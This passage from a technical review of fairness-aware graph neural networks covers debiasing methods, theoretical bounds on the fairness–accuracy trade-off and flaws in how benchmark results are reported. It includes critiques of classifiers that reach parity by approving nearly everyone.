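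where $d(h_v)$ is the discriminator's predicted probability. The first term is smallest when the discriminator can only guess. The second rises with every removed attribute, so that the generator does not delete the whole table. A separate classification loss trains the network to predict the labels.

Because adversarial training may not fully succeed, FairVGNN also caps the weights in the GNN's first layer. If the masks keep attribute $j$ with probability $p_j$, no weight on that attribute may exceed $\epsilon p_j$ in absolute value. With $\epsilon = 1$, the cap is 0.9 for an attribute kept with probability 0.9 and 0.1 for one kept with probability 0.1. Both the mask and the cap reduce the influence of an attribute that reveals the group, even if it also helps predict the label.

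Yang, Liu and colleagues, in *FairSIN*, object that masking attributes and dropping edges inevitably discards useful information together with the sensitive part. Their alternative is to add something that cancels the difference between the groups. For each person it is the average attributes of the neighbours from the other group. Many people have no such neighbours, so a small MLP learns from those who do and estimates the average for everyone:

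$$\tilde x_i = x_i + \delta\,\mathrm{MLP}(x_i)$$

Suppose men average 10 on some attribute and women 6, and the neighbours from the other group are typical of that group. With δ = 0.5, the men's average becomes 10 + 3 = 13 and the women's 6 + 5 = 11, so the difference shrinks from 4 to 2. At δ = 1 it would vanish. In a segregated network, however, the few people with friends in the other group may not be typical of their own group, in which case the difference would not fully cancel.

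This version, FairSIN-F, changes the attributes before training. FairSIN-G instead raises the weight of every edge between groups from 1 to 1 + δ. The full method repeats the correction at each layer of the GNN and adds an adversary. None of the three deletes a column, but they can still reduce accuracy. In FairSIN-F, the added term depends only on the person's own attributes, so the sum cannot contain more information about that person than the original attributes did. The change may make general patterns easier to learn, but it may also give two people with different attributes nearly the same values.

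### PostProcess: changing the finished predictions

PostProcess, the second method of Merchant and Castillo, uses only the GNN's output scores, the predicted labels and each person's group. It needs no access to the training data or the GNN's internals. It randomly selects a share γ of the protected group's members who have a negative prediction, makes their predictions positive and raises their scores to a very high value. Everyone else keeps their original result, so nobody loses a positive prediction.

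Write $r_1$ for the initial share of positive predictions in the protected group and $r_0$ for the share in the other group. Then

$$\Delta_{SP}(\gamma) = \big|\,r_0 - r_1 - \gamma(1-r_1)\,\big|$$

If the protected group's rate $r_1$ is below $r_0$, the gap narrows until γ reaches $(r_0-r_1)/(1-r_1)$, then widens in favour of the protected group. If $r_1$ is already above $r_0$, every flip widens the gap.

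Consider 1,000 invented applicants for credit. The protected group has 200 members, of whom the GNN approves 120 and rejects 80. The other group has 800 members, of whom it approves 560. The approval rates are 60% and 70%. Suppose also that 120 people in the protected group would repay, 100 of them among the approved and 20 among the rejected, and that 450 of the 500 people in the other group who would repay get approval. The table shows the average outcome of the random choice:

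| γ | People flipped | Approved in protected group | ΔSP (percentage points) | ΔEO (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 120 of 200 (60%) | 10 | 6.7 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 128 of 200 (64%) | 6 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 136 of 200 (68%) | 2 | 3.3 |
| 0.25 | 20 | 140 of 200 (70%) | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 24 | 144 of 200 (72%) | 2 | 1.7 |
| 0.4 | 32 | 152 of 200 (76%) | 6 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 48 | 168 of 200 (84%) | 14 | 3.3 |

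No single value of γ closes both the ΔSP and ΔEO gaps here. ΔSP reaches zero at γ = 0.25, when 20 more people have been approved, but ΔEO keeps falling until γ = 0.4, by which time ΔSP has risen back to 6 points.

Merchant and Castillo define a strong version, PostProcess+, which uses the γ that gives the lowest ΔSP. Their mild version, PostProcess−, uses a γ that gives a ΔSP halfway between that minimum and the vanilla model's. In this example, PostProcess+ would use γ = 0.25, and PostProcess− would use γ = 0.125 and leave a gap of 5 points.

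PostProcess loses predictive signal because it selects people at random. Of the 20 people it flips at γ = 0.25, only about 5 would repay, because the rejected group contains three people who would not repay for every one who would. The other 15 now have higher scores than almost everyone who would repay. In the earlier example with ten loan applicants, group B has four rejected members, and γ = 0.25 flips one of them. Moving B2 to the top gave an AUC-ROC of 0.96, and moving B3 gave 0.72. B4 and B5 have the same effect as B3, so the average over the four is 0.78, a loss of 14 points. A single flip has an exaggerated effect in a group this small.

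Much of that loss comes from details of PostProcess's design. Flipping the prediction for the rejected person with the highest score would have selected B2. If PostProcess changed only the predicted labels and not the scores, ΔSP would fall by just as much and AUC-ROC would stay at 0.92. The wrongly approved applicants would lower accuracy instead.

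## When theory says fairness must cost accuracy

Some of the accuracy lost to debiasing depends on how a method works, and a better design could avoid it. But under statistical parity, some loss is unavoidable when the true outcome rates differ between groups. Suppose 70 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women would repay a loan. A lender who approves 60 of each must reject at least 10 men who would repay and approve at least 10 women who would not, however good the data.

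### The base-rate bound

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a general version of this for any classifier, with or without a graph. For group $g$, write $p_g$ for the base rate (the share whose true label is positive), $r_g$ for the share predicted positive and $E_g$ for the error rate. Only wrong predictions can make $r_g$ differ from $p_g$, so $E_g \ge |p_g - r_g|$. Going from one base rate to the other by way of the two prediction rates gives

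$$|p_0-p_1| \;\le\; |p_0-r_0| + |r_0-r_1| + |r_1-p_1| \;\le\; E_0 + \Delta_{SP} + E_1$$

and therefore

$$E_0 + E_1 \;\ge\; |p_0-p_1| - \Delta_{SP}$$

Under exact parity (ΔSP = 0), the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates, so at least one group has an error rate of half that difference or more. This bound does not weight the error rates by group size. If the smaller group is a share $w$ of the population, the overall error rate can be as low as $w\,|p_0-p_1|$, which happens when a classifier makes all its mistakes in the smaller group. Overall accuracy can therefore be high even when the smaller group's error rate is also high.

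Zhao and Gordon tested their theory on census records, with high income as the label and gender as the sensitive attribute. The base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, a difference of 19.7 percentage points. They trained an ordinary neural network without a graph, then added an adversary like FairGNN's at increasing strength:

| Adversary's weight | Overall error (%) | Sum of group errors (points) | ΔSP (points) |
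|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 27.5 | 18.9 |
| 1 | 16.2 | 28.6 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 16.6 | 29.5 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 20.1 | 36.0 | 2.8 |

Errors rose as the gap narrowed, which is consistent with the theory, but the bound did not require this rise. At exact parity, the group errors must sum to at least 19.7 points, and they already summed to 27.5 without an adversary. Closing most of the gap added less than one point of overall error, and the last 0.4-point reduction in ΔSP added 3.5 more.

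### Which decisions have to change

To find out how much accuracy an imperfect classifier must give up, one has to know whose predictions change. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, worked this out for the best possible classifier. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that a person with attributes $x$ has a positive label, $g(x)$ the probability that the person belongs to group 1, and $q$ that group's share of the population. When both kinds of error count equally, the most accurate way to narrow ΔSP is to predict a positive label if

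$$\eta(x) > \tfrac12 + \lambda\,\big(g(x) - q\big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. With $q = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, an applicant whose attributes point to group 1 with 90% probability needs a repayment probability above 0.58, and one whose attributes point to it with 10% probability needs only 0.42. Each changed decision adds $|2\eta(x)-1|$ expected errors. Rejecting someone with a 55% chance of repaying adds 0.1, while rejecting someone with a 95% chance adds 0.9.

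Debiasing reduces accuracy only slightly if it changes borderline predictions, but substantially if the attributes that predict the label also predict the group, because confident predictions then have to change too. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion. Menon and Williamson also proved that each equal step towards parity loses at least as much accuracy as the one before. Their analysis assumes that the true probabilities are known, and a network trained on a few hundred labels may lose more.

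### Base rates in the published datasets

Applying the bound requires only the number of people with each label in each group. Qian and colleagues published these counts for German, Bail and Credit, and for Sport and Occupation, two graphs they built from Twitter accounts. The task in Sport is to predict whether an athlete plays basketball in the NBA or baseball in MLB, and the task in Occupation is to predict whether a user works in psychology or computer science. *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (Sasaki, 2025) gives counts for three graphs of people drawn from online knowledge bases, where the label is also an occupation.

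In Credit, 21,409 of the 27,315 people in the larger age group have a positive label, or 78.4%. In the smaller group it is 1,955 of 2,685, or 72.8%. The difference is 5.6 points. To equalise the rates without touching the larger group, a perfect classifier would have to make about 150 wrong predictions among 30,000 people, or 0.5%. The same calculation for the other graphs gives:

| Dataset | Groups | Base rate, larger group | Base rate, smaller group | Difference (points) | Lowest overall error under exact parity |
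|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YAGO | Nationality | 48.6% | 46.5% | 2.1 | 0.4% |
| Credit | Age | 78.4% | 72.8% | 5.6 | 0.5% |
| German | Gender | 72.3% | 64.8% | 7.5 | 2.3% |
| Bail | Race | 33.9% | 41.4% | 7.5 | 3.7% |
| DBpedia | Nationality | 67.1% | 54.6% | 12.5 | 6.0% |
| Occupation | Gender | 15.7% | 49.2% | 33.5 | 16.6% |
| Wikidata | Gender | 77.0% | 21.3% | 55.7 | 10.2% |
| Sport | Race | 92.3% | 6.8% | 85.5 | 42.5% |

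On the two smaller Pokec samples that Sasaki used, the base rates differ by about 3 points. The unavoidable loss of accuracy is therefore small on the graphs that most studies use. It is also far smaller than the error rates of real models. For example, a vanilla GCN mislabelled about a quarter of the people in Credit when Qian and colleagues tested it.

The Sport dataset is the exception. Most of its baseball players are white and most of its basketball players are Black, so predicting a player's league is nearly the same as predicting race. A vanilla GCN classified 95% of the players correctly, but no classifier with exact parity could exceed 57.5% accuracy. FairGNN removed almost none of the parity gap.

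Wikidata has the second-largest difference, yet the vanilla GCN in Sasaki's standard setting had a ΔSP of only 2.0 points. Its accuracy was 67.1%, and 66.8% of the labelled people are politicians, so the network probably classified almost everyone as a politician. That satisfies parity but loses much more accuracy than the bound requires.

### AUC-ROC, equal opportunity and the YAGO graph

The bound applies to error rates, and parity at a single cut-off need not lower AUC-ROC. In the earlier example of ten loan applicants, a cut-off that approves nobody brings ΔSP to zero and leaves AUC-ROC at 0.92. The error rates are then 60% in group A and 40% in group B, which add up to 100 points, well above the bound's minimum of 20. Menon and Williamson left ranking measures such as AUC-ROC to future work.

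A stricter form of parity does limit AUC-ROC. Suppose the scores must have the same distribution in both groups, as they would if FairGNN's adversary fully succeeded. The best possible ranking then orders each group perfectly and scores everyone by their rank within their own group. It can misorder a pair only when a positive case from the group with the higher base rate meets a negative case from the other group. Counting those pairs gives

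$$\text{highest AUC-ROC} = 1 - \tfrac12\varphi^2$$

where $\varphi$ is the correlation between label and group. For Credit the ceiling is less than 0.1 points below a perfect score, and for German and Bail about 0.3 points. It is 10 points below on Wikidata and 37 on Sport, where no such model could exceed 0.63. Like the error bound, this is a limit on perfect predictors, and a model with an AUC-ROC of 0.75 on Credit could lose far more or nothing at all.

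Equal opportunity is compatible with perfect accuracy whatever the base rates, because a perfect classifier gives a positive prediction to everyone whose true label is positive, which makes ΔEO zero. Closing this gap can still reduce an imperfect classifier's accuracy. In Menon and Williamson's analysis, the loss depends on how well the attributes predict group membership among people with a positive label.

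Differences in base rates also fail to explain some of the widest gaps. On YAGO they differ by 2.1 points, but Sasaki's vanilla GCN had a ΔSP of 24.4 points. Zhao and Gordon's argument also works in reverse:

$$\Delta_{SP} \;\le\; |p_0-p_1| + E_0 + E_1$$

The two groups' error rates on YAGO must therefore have summed to at least 22.3 points. Nearly all of the gap came from errors that affected Western and non-Western people differently, so a sufficiently accurate model could not have had so wide a gap. Accuracy and parity are therefore compatible in principle on this graph, even though AUC-ROC and ΔSP tended to rise together across the models Sasaki trained.

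### How message passing can widen a gap

The graph itself may be one source of such gaps. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *FMP*, asked when one round of GCN-style averaging makes groups easier to tell apart. Their model is a random graph in which the chance of a link between two people depends only on whether they belong to the same group. Attributes are normally distributed, with the same variance in both groups but different means.

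As in the earlier income example, averaging narrows both the difference between the groups and the spread within each. The groups become easier to tell apart if

$$(\nu_1-\nu_2)^2 \,\min(\zeta_1,\zeta_2) > 1$$

Here $\nu_1-\nu_2$ is the fraction of the difference between the averages that remains after averaging over neighbours, and $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ are the expected numbers of people, including the person themselves, in the average for someone in each group. For two groups of equal size with sensitive homophily $h$, the remaining fraction is about $2h-1$. With 19 neighbours per person, the condition holds when $h$ exceeds roughly 0.61. More links per person lower this threshold.

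*FairSample* (Cong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reports that 95–96% of edges in the two Pokec graphs join people from the same region, but only 46–47% join people of the same gender. The condition for amplification therefore holds easily for region and fails for gender, so the same friendships can amplify one attribute and not the other. Cong and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the difference between the groups' average raw outputs for a GCN without nonlinear functions. The main term of this limit is the difference between the groups' average attributes multiplied by the difference in how likely a random walk from each group is to end in a given group. Balanced neighbourhoods make that term zero, but a second term, for variation within the groups, remains.

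These theorems concern representations and raw outputs, while ΔSP also depends on what the classifier learns and on its cut-off. Jiang and colleagues' condition is sufficient but not necessary. Racial homophily on Bail, calculated from Qian and colleagues' edge counts, is 0.52, which is too low to meet the condition. But their GCN had a ΔSP of 7.4 points, compared with 0.8 for an MLP that ignored the edges.

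Edges can create a gap between groups even when their base rates are almost equal. In Syn-1, an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes built by Qian and colleagues, the base rates differ by 0.7 points. An MLP had a ΔSP of 1.8 points and an AUC-ROC of 0.873, while a GCN raised ΔSP to 11.0 points and AUC-ROC to 0.946. Qian and colleagues had linked negative cases in group 0 and positive cases in group 1 more densely than the rest. The GCN correctly classified about 95% of negative cases and 82% of positive cases in group 0, compared with about 79% of negative cases and 92% of positive cases in group 1. Its errors lowered the rate of positive predictions in group 0 and raised it in group 1.

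*On Graph Neural Network Fairness in the Presence of Heterophilous Neighborhoods* compares architectures on artificial graphs with balanced labels and groups. In nearly all kinds of neighbourhood, GCN and two similar designs had wider gaps between groups and lower F1 scores (a measure of classification accuracy) than GraphSAGE and three other designs that keep a node's own vector separate from its neighbours' vectors. The difference was greatest where one group dominated the neighbourhood. Weakening the group signal in the attributes to a quarter of its strength barely helped the GCN-type models. These results support the idea that GraphSAGE's separate channel can limit amplification. However, the study averaged results over each set of designs, and its attributes, as described, carried information about the group but not the label.

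*Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026) points out that repeated layers can compound the amplification. *FairProp* (2026) adds that edges also carry information about the label, so correcting them to reduce bias disturbs that information too. Removing a gap that comes from message passing may therefore substantially reduce accuracy in practice, even where equal base rates would allow parity with no loss of accuracy.

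### If the labels are biased

All these results assume that the recorded labels are correct. In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) objected that researchers cite biased labels as a reason to debias a model and then use the same labels to measure its accuracy. In simulations where they controlled the bias and knew the unbiased labels, they found that fairness can often improve accuracy.

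Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people, 60 of whom would repay a loan, but the records wrongly list 20 of group B's repayers as defaulters. The recorded base rates are then 60% for group A and 40% for group B. A model that predicts true repayment perfectly approves 60 people in each group, so its ΔSP is zero. When it is scored against the records, its error rate in group B is 20% and its overall AUC-ROC is 0.90. A model that reproduces the records scores an AUC-ROC of 1 against them, with a ΔSP of 20 points. When both models are scored against true repayment, the second model's AUC-ROC is 0.92 and the first model's is 1. The fairer model appears less accurate in this example only because the recorded labels are wrong.

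*Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta et al., 2019) proves that for any biased dataset there are ideal distributions on which one classifier is both optimally fair and optimally accurate, even if that classifier shows a trade-off on the recorded data. But these distributions may not describe the real population. Recorded base rates may differ because of errors, real differences between groups, or both.

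Enforcing parity may not correct biased labels. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that minimising a fairness measure on biased data does not always recover the fair distribution. Its example is a US healthcare algorithm that used past spending as a stand-in for medical need, although less had been spent on Black patients than on other patients with the same needs. Equalising the groups' rates would not identify the patients whose need the spending figures understated. In the loan example, a lender could reach parity by approving 20 real defaulters in group B. That lender would be wrong about 40 people in the group, compared with 20 for a lender who followed the records. One reviewer of Wick and colleagues' paper, in comments that NeurIPS (2019) published, noted that all its experiments used synthetic data and that its method assumed access to unbiased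 unlabelled data.

The objection is stronger for some graphs than for others. An athlete's league is a matter of record, so mislabelling cannot explain the 85.5-point difference on Sport. On Wikidata, the occupations may be correct, but the selection of people may be biased if women in some professions are less likely to have an entry. Credit, German and Bail each come with a single set of labels, so when a study finds a drop in AUC-ROC on them, we cannot tell how much of the drop would remain if predictions were scored against unbiased labels.

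## What the methods' developers report, and what accuracy and F1 hide

Papers that introduce a debiasing method usually report that it narrows the gaps with little loss of predictive performance. In an early example, Agarwal and colleagues found that moderate values of λ barely lowered performance when they applied NIFTY to GIN on German. Newer papers use NIFTY, EDITS and FairVGNN as baselines. Some of these papers measure predictive performance only by accuracy and F1, which makes it hard to tell whether AUC-ROC fell.

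F1 combines precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, with recall, the share of positive cases that the model finds. With TP, FP and FN for the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Correctly rejected people do not appear in this formula.

### Tests on more than one architecture

In *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing*, Wo, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested their method, Fair-ICD, on GCN, GIN and GraphSAGE. When an edge joins two people from the same group, Fair-ICD replaces the neighbour with a similar person from the other group. On Pokec-n, this raises the average number of neighbours from the other region from 0.73 to 8.13, while the average degree stays at 16.5. The number of people with no such neighbour falls from 46,134 to 8,183. As in FairSIN, a small MLP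 learns to predict the average of the new neighbourhood, and the method adds that prediction to each person's attributes. Fair-ICD then applies an adversary to the final representations.

The table gives changes from the vanilla model in points, averaged over five runs on Pokec-n:

| Method | Architecture | Accuracy change | F1 change | ΔSP, vanilla → debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairGNN | GCN | −1.2 | −2.1 | 3.8 → 3.3 |
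| FairGNN | GIN | −2.2 | −3.1 | 3.7 → 3.8 |
| FairGNN | GraphSAGE | −2.0 | −1.4 | 3.1 → 3.0 |
| NIFTY | GCN | −1.3 | −3.7 | 3.8 → 1.2 |
| NIFTY | GIN | −2.9 | −6.1 | 3.7 → 3.8 |
| NIFTY | GraphSAGE | −0.6 | −5.5 | 3.1 → 3.8 |
| FairVGNN | GCN | −2.5 | −2.9 | 3.8 → 1.7 |
| FairVGNN | GIN | −0.9 | +0.1 | 3.7 → 1.9 |
| FairVGNN | GraphSAGE | −0.5 | +0.3 | 3.1 → 1.1 |
| Fair-ICD | GCN | +0.5 | −0.2 | 3.8 → 0.7 |
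| Fair-ICD | GIN | +0.4 | +0.2 | 3.7 → 1.4 |
| Fair-ICD | GraphSAGE | +0.3 | +1.2 | 3.1 → 1.2 |

EDITS ran out of memory on a 24-gigabyte graphics card with all three architectures, as the size of its edge table would suggest.

The same method can have quite different effects on different architectures. FairVGNN lost almost three points of F1 with GCN and none with GIN or GraphSAGE. NIFTY narrowed ΔSP only with GCN. The measured loss also depends on the metric. With GraphSAGE, NIFTY's accuracy fell by about half a point and its F1 by more than five. This happens when a model misses more positive cases but makes fewer false positive predictions, so the two changes nearly cancel in accuracy.

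In Wo and colleagues' own results, Fair-ICD appears to reduce bias with almost no loss of predictive performance, but these results come from a single graph on which the vanilla models' fairness gaps were only three to four points, with a standard deviation of about one. They tuned Fair-ICD's settings and do not say how they tuned the methods they compared it with. They motivate Fair-ICD with an experiment in which dropping edges and masking attributes both reduce accuracy. The figures for those two strategies are identical to those for NIFTY and FairVGNN in the final comparison, so the experiment provides no separate evidence about edge dropping or masking. NIFTY and FairVGNN also do much more than drop edges or mask attributes.

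*Grad2Fair* tests single-layer GCN and GIN models on Bail, Credit, Pokec-z and Pokec-n. Its method works without knowing anyone's group. It first trains a model on the people whom that model already classifies with confidence, which exaggerates its bias. It then trains a second model that gives extra weight to people the first one misclassified, and the most weight to those whose errors are most sensitive to small changes in their attributes. The paper reports averages over five runs but no AUC-ROC. It describes a grid search for every method compared, which is fairer to the baselines than most papers are.

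On Credit, every reported metric improved. With GCN, accuracy rose from 73.8% to 75.0% and F1 from 82.1% to 84.2%, while ΔSP fell from 11.9 to 4.7 points. With GIN, accuracy and F1 rose by less than half a point each, and ΔSP fell from 11.3 to 4.9. The social networks showed a more typical trade-off. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on Pokec-n with GCN and by 1.6 on Pokec-z with GIN, while ΔSP fell by about two points in both cases.

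Grad2Fair did less well on Bail. With GCN, its F1 was 3.1 points below that of FairGKD, which also needs no group information, while its ΔSP was only 1.1 points lower. With GIN, *Grad2Fair* reports a significant drop in F1. It suggests this may be because edges built from similar attributes give confident and unconfident cases much the same surroundings, which leaves the first stage little difference to exaggerate. For Credit and Pokec-n, two of the four graphs, the reported results use only the second of the method's two stages, after tests in which removing the first helped.

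### AUC-ROC in developers' comparisons

*Learning Fair Graph Representations with Multi-View Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports AUC-ROC, but only for GCN. Its method, FairMIB, separately encodes the attributes, the edges and a smoothed mixture of the two, then compresses each encoding. During training the classifier also receives each person's group directly, so the encodings are less likely to carry it. Liu and colleagues used five seeds for the comparison, and for the baselines they either kept the official settings or ran a grid search.

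The table shows the AUC change in points relative to vanilla GCN:

| Method | German | Bail | Credit | Pokec-z | Pokec-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIFTY | −4.7 | −9.2 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| EDITS | −4.1 | −1.0 | +0.2 | out of memory | out of memory |
| FairGNN | −6.1 | 0.0 | −0.9 | +0.7 | −0.6 |
| FairVGNN | −1.4 | −1.7 | −1.5 | not available | +1.1 |
| FairMIB | −7.9 | +1.8 | +0.7 | +0.7 | +1.2 |

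Outside the German dataset, every change except NIFTY's on Bail is within two points. On German, all eight debiasing methods that Liu and colleagues tested had a higher F1 than the vanilla GCN but a lower AUC-ROC, by 1.4 to 13.7 points. With FairMIB, F1 rose from 80.8% to 82.5% while AUC-ROC fell from 73.5 to 65.6. Liu and colleagues use German as their example of narrowing fairness gaps while keeping utility competitive, but they do not mention the AUC-ROC loss when they discuss the result.

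Such re-runs may be less independent than they look. Liu and colleagues and Wo and colleagues report the same F1 for NIFTY on Pokec-n, 64.02 with a standard deviation of 1.26, although their accuracies differ. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to match to two decimals in both the mean and the standard deviation, so at least one group probably took the figure from elsewhere.

*Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* also reports AUC. Its methods modify neural sheaf diffusion, a generalisation of GCN that learns a small matrix for each end of an edge where GCN uses fixed weights. They make patterns that align with group membership fade faster as information spreads through the graph. The paper tests them alongside five existing debiasing methods on the smaller Pokec samples, a rebuilt German graph, and two further datasets, NBA and Compas. NBA covers 403 basketball players;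 the label is whether a player's salary is above the median, and the sensitive attribute is nationality. Compas covers 6,172 criminal defendants; the label is whether a defendant reoffended, and the sensitive attribute is race.

| AUC-ROC (%) | NBA | Pokec-n | Pokec-z | German | Compas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla GCN | 66.8 | 74.6 | 74.7 | 52.1 | 71.3 |
| FairDrop | 71.2 | 74.8 | 75.0 | 50.0 | 71.5 |
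| Undersampling | 71.3 | 72.8 | 73.6 | 52.8 | 71.1 |
| FairGNN | 69.5 | 73.6 | 75.0 | 50.0 | 71.2 |
| FairSIN | 71.3 | 68.8 | 74.2 | 52.7 | 68.8 |
| NIFTY | 49.2 | 76.0 | 76.3 | 50.0 | 57.2 |

Compas is the clearest case of debiasing with little loss of predictive performance. Undersampling reduced ΔSP from 30.0 to 9.8 points and FairGNN reduced it to 13.0, and both stayed within 0.2 points of the vanilla GCN's AUC-ROC. NIFTY lost 14 points of AUC-ROC on the same graph and raised ΔSP to 39.6.

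However, these AUC differences do not isolate the effect of debiasing. For FairGNN, FairSIN and NIFTY, the search could choose GCN, GraphSAGE or GAT (a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour), so the debiased model may have a different architecture from the GCN in the first row. GIN was not an option. The search ran 200 trials per method and kept the model with the highest validation accuracy among those with a ΔSP below 20 points. According to the paper, this rule may explain some of the worst baseline results.

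It also tested its three modifications on a plain GCN, using the NBA dataset. AUC-ROC rose from 66.1 to between 68.3 and 70.0, and ΔSP fell from 11.3 points to between 8.1 and 9.4. The paper calls this a success, but ΔEO widened from 19.1 points to between 27.7 and 35.3, so whether fairness improved depends on which gap is used. The test set held only about 100 players, and the uncertainty on these gaps is several points or more.

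### A classifier that approves everyone

On German, the AUC figures in that last table are close to 50, so the models ranked clients hardly better than chance. But their accuracy and F1 figures look respectable. FairGNN, NIFTY and FairDrop each had an accuracy of 71.2%, an F1 of 83.2% and a ΔSP of zero.

A classifier that ignores its input produces exactly these numbers. Suppose a share $p$ of clients are good risks and the lender approves everyone. Accuracy is then $p$. Precision is also $p$, recall is 1, and

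$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

A model that approves every client in the German dataset, where 70% are good risks, has an accuracy of 70% and an F1 of 82.4%. Its ΔSP and ΔEO are both zero, and if it also gives everyone the same score, its AUC-ROC is 0.5. The test set in *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* evidently contained 71.2% good risks, since approving everyone would then give the reported F1 of 83.2%. The paper lists a ΔEO of 6.4 points for the three methods, which is impossible if they approved everyone, so that column must contain some error. GraphSAGE and GAT without debiasing rejected every client, which gave them an accuracy of 28.8% and an F1 and ΔSP of zero.

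Selecting models by accuracy under a cap on ΔSP can easily lead to this outcome, because few models on the German dataset are much more accurate than one that approves everyone.

Logistic regression, a simple model that uses no graph, had exactly the same accuracy, F1 and ΔSP as FairGNN in that test. Only its AUC-ROC, at 77.1, differed. Like FairGNN, it scored every client above the cut-off, but it mostly ranked good risks above bad ones. A lender could therefore make useful decisions by raising the cut-off, which would not work with FairGNN's scores.

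Most cases are less extreme, and published tables rarely say how many people a model approved. The number can be worked out from accuracy and F1. Write $A$ for accuracy and $t$ for the true positives as a share of all people. Every error is either a false positive or a false negative, so $F_1 = 2t/(2t+1-A)$, and therefore

$$t = \frac{F_1\,(1-A)}{2\,(1-F_1)}, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{1-A-p+t}{1-p}$$

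The false positive rate is the share of people with a negative label whom the model predicts positive. In the German dataset, false positives are bad risks who get credit. The values in the last column below come from the formula with $p = 0.7$ and are approximate, because the published figures are averages over several runs.

| German, GCN | Tested by | Accuracy | F1 | ΔSP | AUC-ROC | Bad risks approved |
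|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone | (calculated) | 70.0 | 82.4 | 0 | 50.0 | 100% |
| Vanilla | Qian and colleagues | 71.5 | 80.0 | 36.7 | 73.8 | about 52% |
| FairGNN | Qian and colleagues | 69.8 | 82.1 | 1.8 | 62.5 | about 98% |
| Vanilla | Liu and colleagues | 71.0 | 80.8 | 33.8 | 73.5 | about 66% |
| FairVGNN | Liu and colleagues | 70.2 | 82.1 | 1.7 | 72.1 | about 95% |
| FairMIB | Liu and colleagues | 70.2 | 82.5 | 0.4 | 65.6 | about 99% |

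In Qian and colleagues' re-test, FairGNN approved nearly everybody, and its AUC-ROC fell by 11.3 points. A reader who saw only accuracy, F1 and ΔSP would miss both problems, because accuracy fell by only 1.7 points, F1 improved, and the 35-point ΔSP gap disappeared.

A small ΔSP was then almost guaranteed, because FairGNN rejected only about 1.3% of clients. Women make up about 31% of the graph, so even if every rejected client had been a woman, the approval rates would have differed by only about four points. The figure of 1.8 is therefore very weak evidence on whether FairGNN treats men and women more alike at a cut-off that a bank would use.

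AUC-ROC can also hide a problem, as FairVGNN's row shows. Its ranking was almost as good as the vanilla model's, yet at the usual cut-off it approved about 95% of the bad risks. A higher cut-off would make the decisions useful again but might also bring back the gap between men and women, and ΔSP measured at one cut-off can't show whether it would.

### False positives on Credit

Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *FairGSE*, made this problem their subject. They call it the false positive rate shortcut: a method improves its fairness scores by predicting a positive label for almost everyone. They tested seven existing methods and their own on GCN, with the settings that each method's developers recommend. These are their results on Credit for the methods with the relevant figures:

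| Method | Accuracy | AUC-ROC | AUC change | False positive rate | ΔSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla GCN | 75.7 | 74.1 | – | 46.0 | 14.6 |
| FairVGNN | 70.8 (doubtful) | 70.8 | −3.3 | 90.7 | 3.1 |
| FairSIN | 77.9 | 72.0 | −2.1 | 99.8 | 0.5 |
| FairINV | 57.4 | 71.1 | −3.0 | 70.9 | 4.9 |
| DAB-GNN | 77.0 | 62.2 | −11.8 | 78.4 | 1.6 |
| FairGP | 78.0 | 64.2 | −9.8 | 84.7 | 0.7 |
| FairGSE | 75.1 | 74.5 | +0.5 | 41.5 | 5.1 |

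FairVGNN has the same value and the same standard deviation for accuracy and AUC-ROC, so one of the two is probably a copying error.

FairSIN's accuracy of 77.88% equals the share of positive labels in Credit, and its F1 of 87.56% matches that of a classifier that predicts positive for every case. It had the second-highest accuracy and the smallest ΔSP in the table, but it identified almost none of the negative cases. Its AUC-ROC fell by only two points, so its scores preserved most of the ranking. DAB-GNN and FairGP lost 10 to 12 points of AUC-ROC while their accuracy rose, although DAB-GNN's results varied widely between runs. EDITS had a false positive rate of 42.7%, so it did not predict positive for nearly every case, but it reduced ΔSP only to 11.5 points.

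The meaning of a false positive depends on how the dataset codes its label. In Credit, a positive label almost certainly means that the person did not default. *FairGSE* reports that 78% of the labels are positive, and it is hard to believe that more than three-quarters of a bank's cardholders defaulted. The paper's introduction uses this meaning when it warns that models with many false positives classify people with poor credit as reliable, but a few lines earlier it describes FairSIN as classifying nearly all customers as defaulters.

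This distinction reverses the practical harm. FairSIN would have cleared nearly every customer who went on to default, rather than turning away nearly every customer. The test set, a quarter of the dataset, contains about 1,660 defaulters. The vanilla GCN identified roughly 900 of them and FairSIN about four.

Approving everyone works less well where the labels are balanced. In the two Pokec graphs, 51% and 54% of labels are positive, so a model that approved everyone would be only about that accurate, and the failure would be obvious. Most false positive rates on these graphs were between 18% and 39%. The exception was FairVGNN on Pokec-z, at 59%, with large differences between runs and an accuracy nearly eight points below the vanilla model's. FairSIN lost 3.8 points of AUC-ROC on Pokec-n and 2.3 on Pokec-z, while FairGNN gained 1.1 and 1.7.

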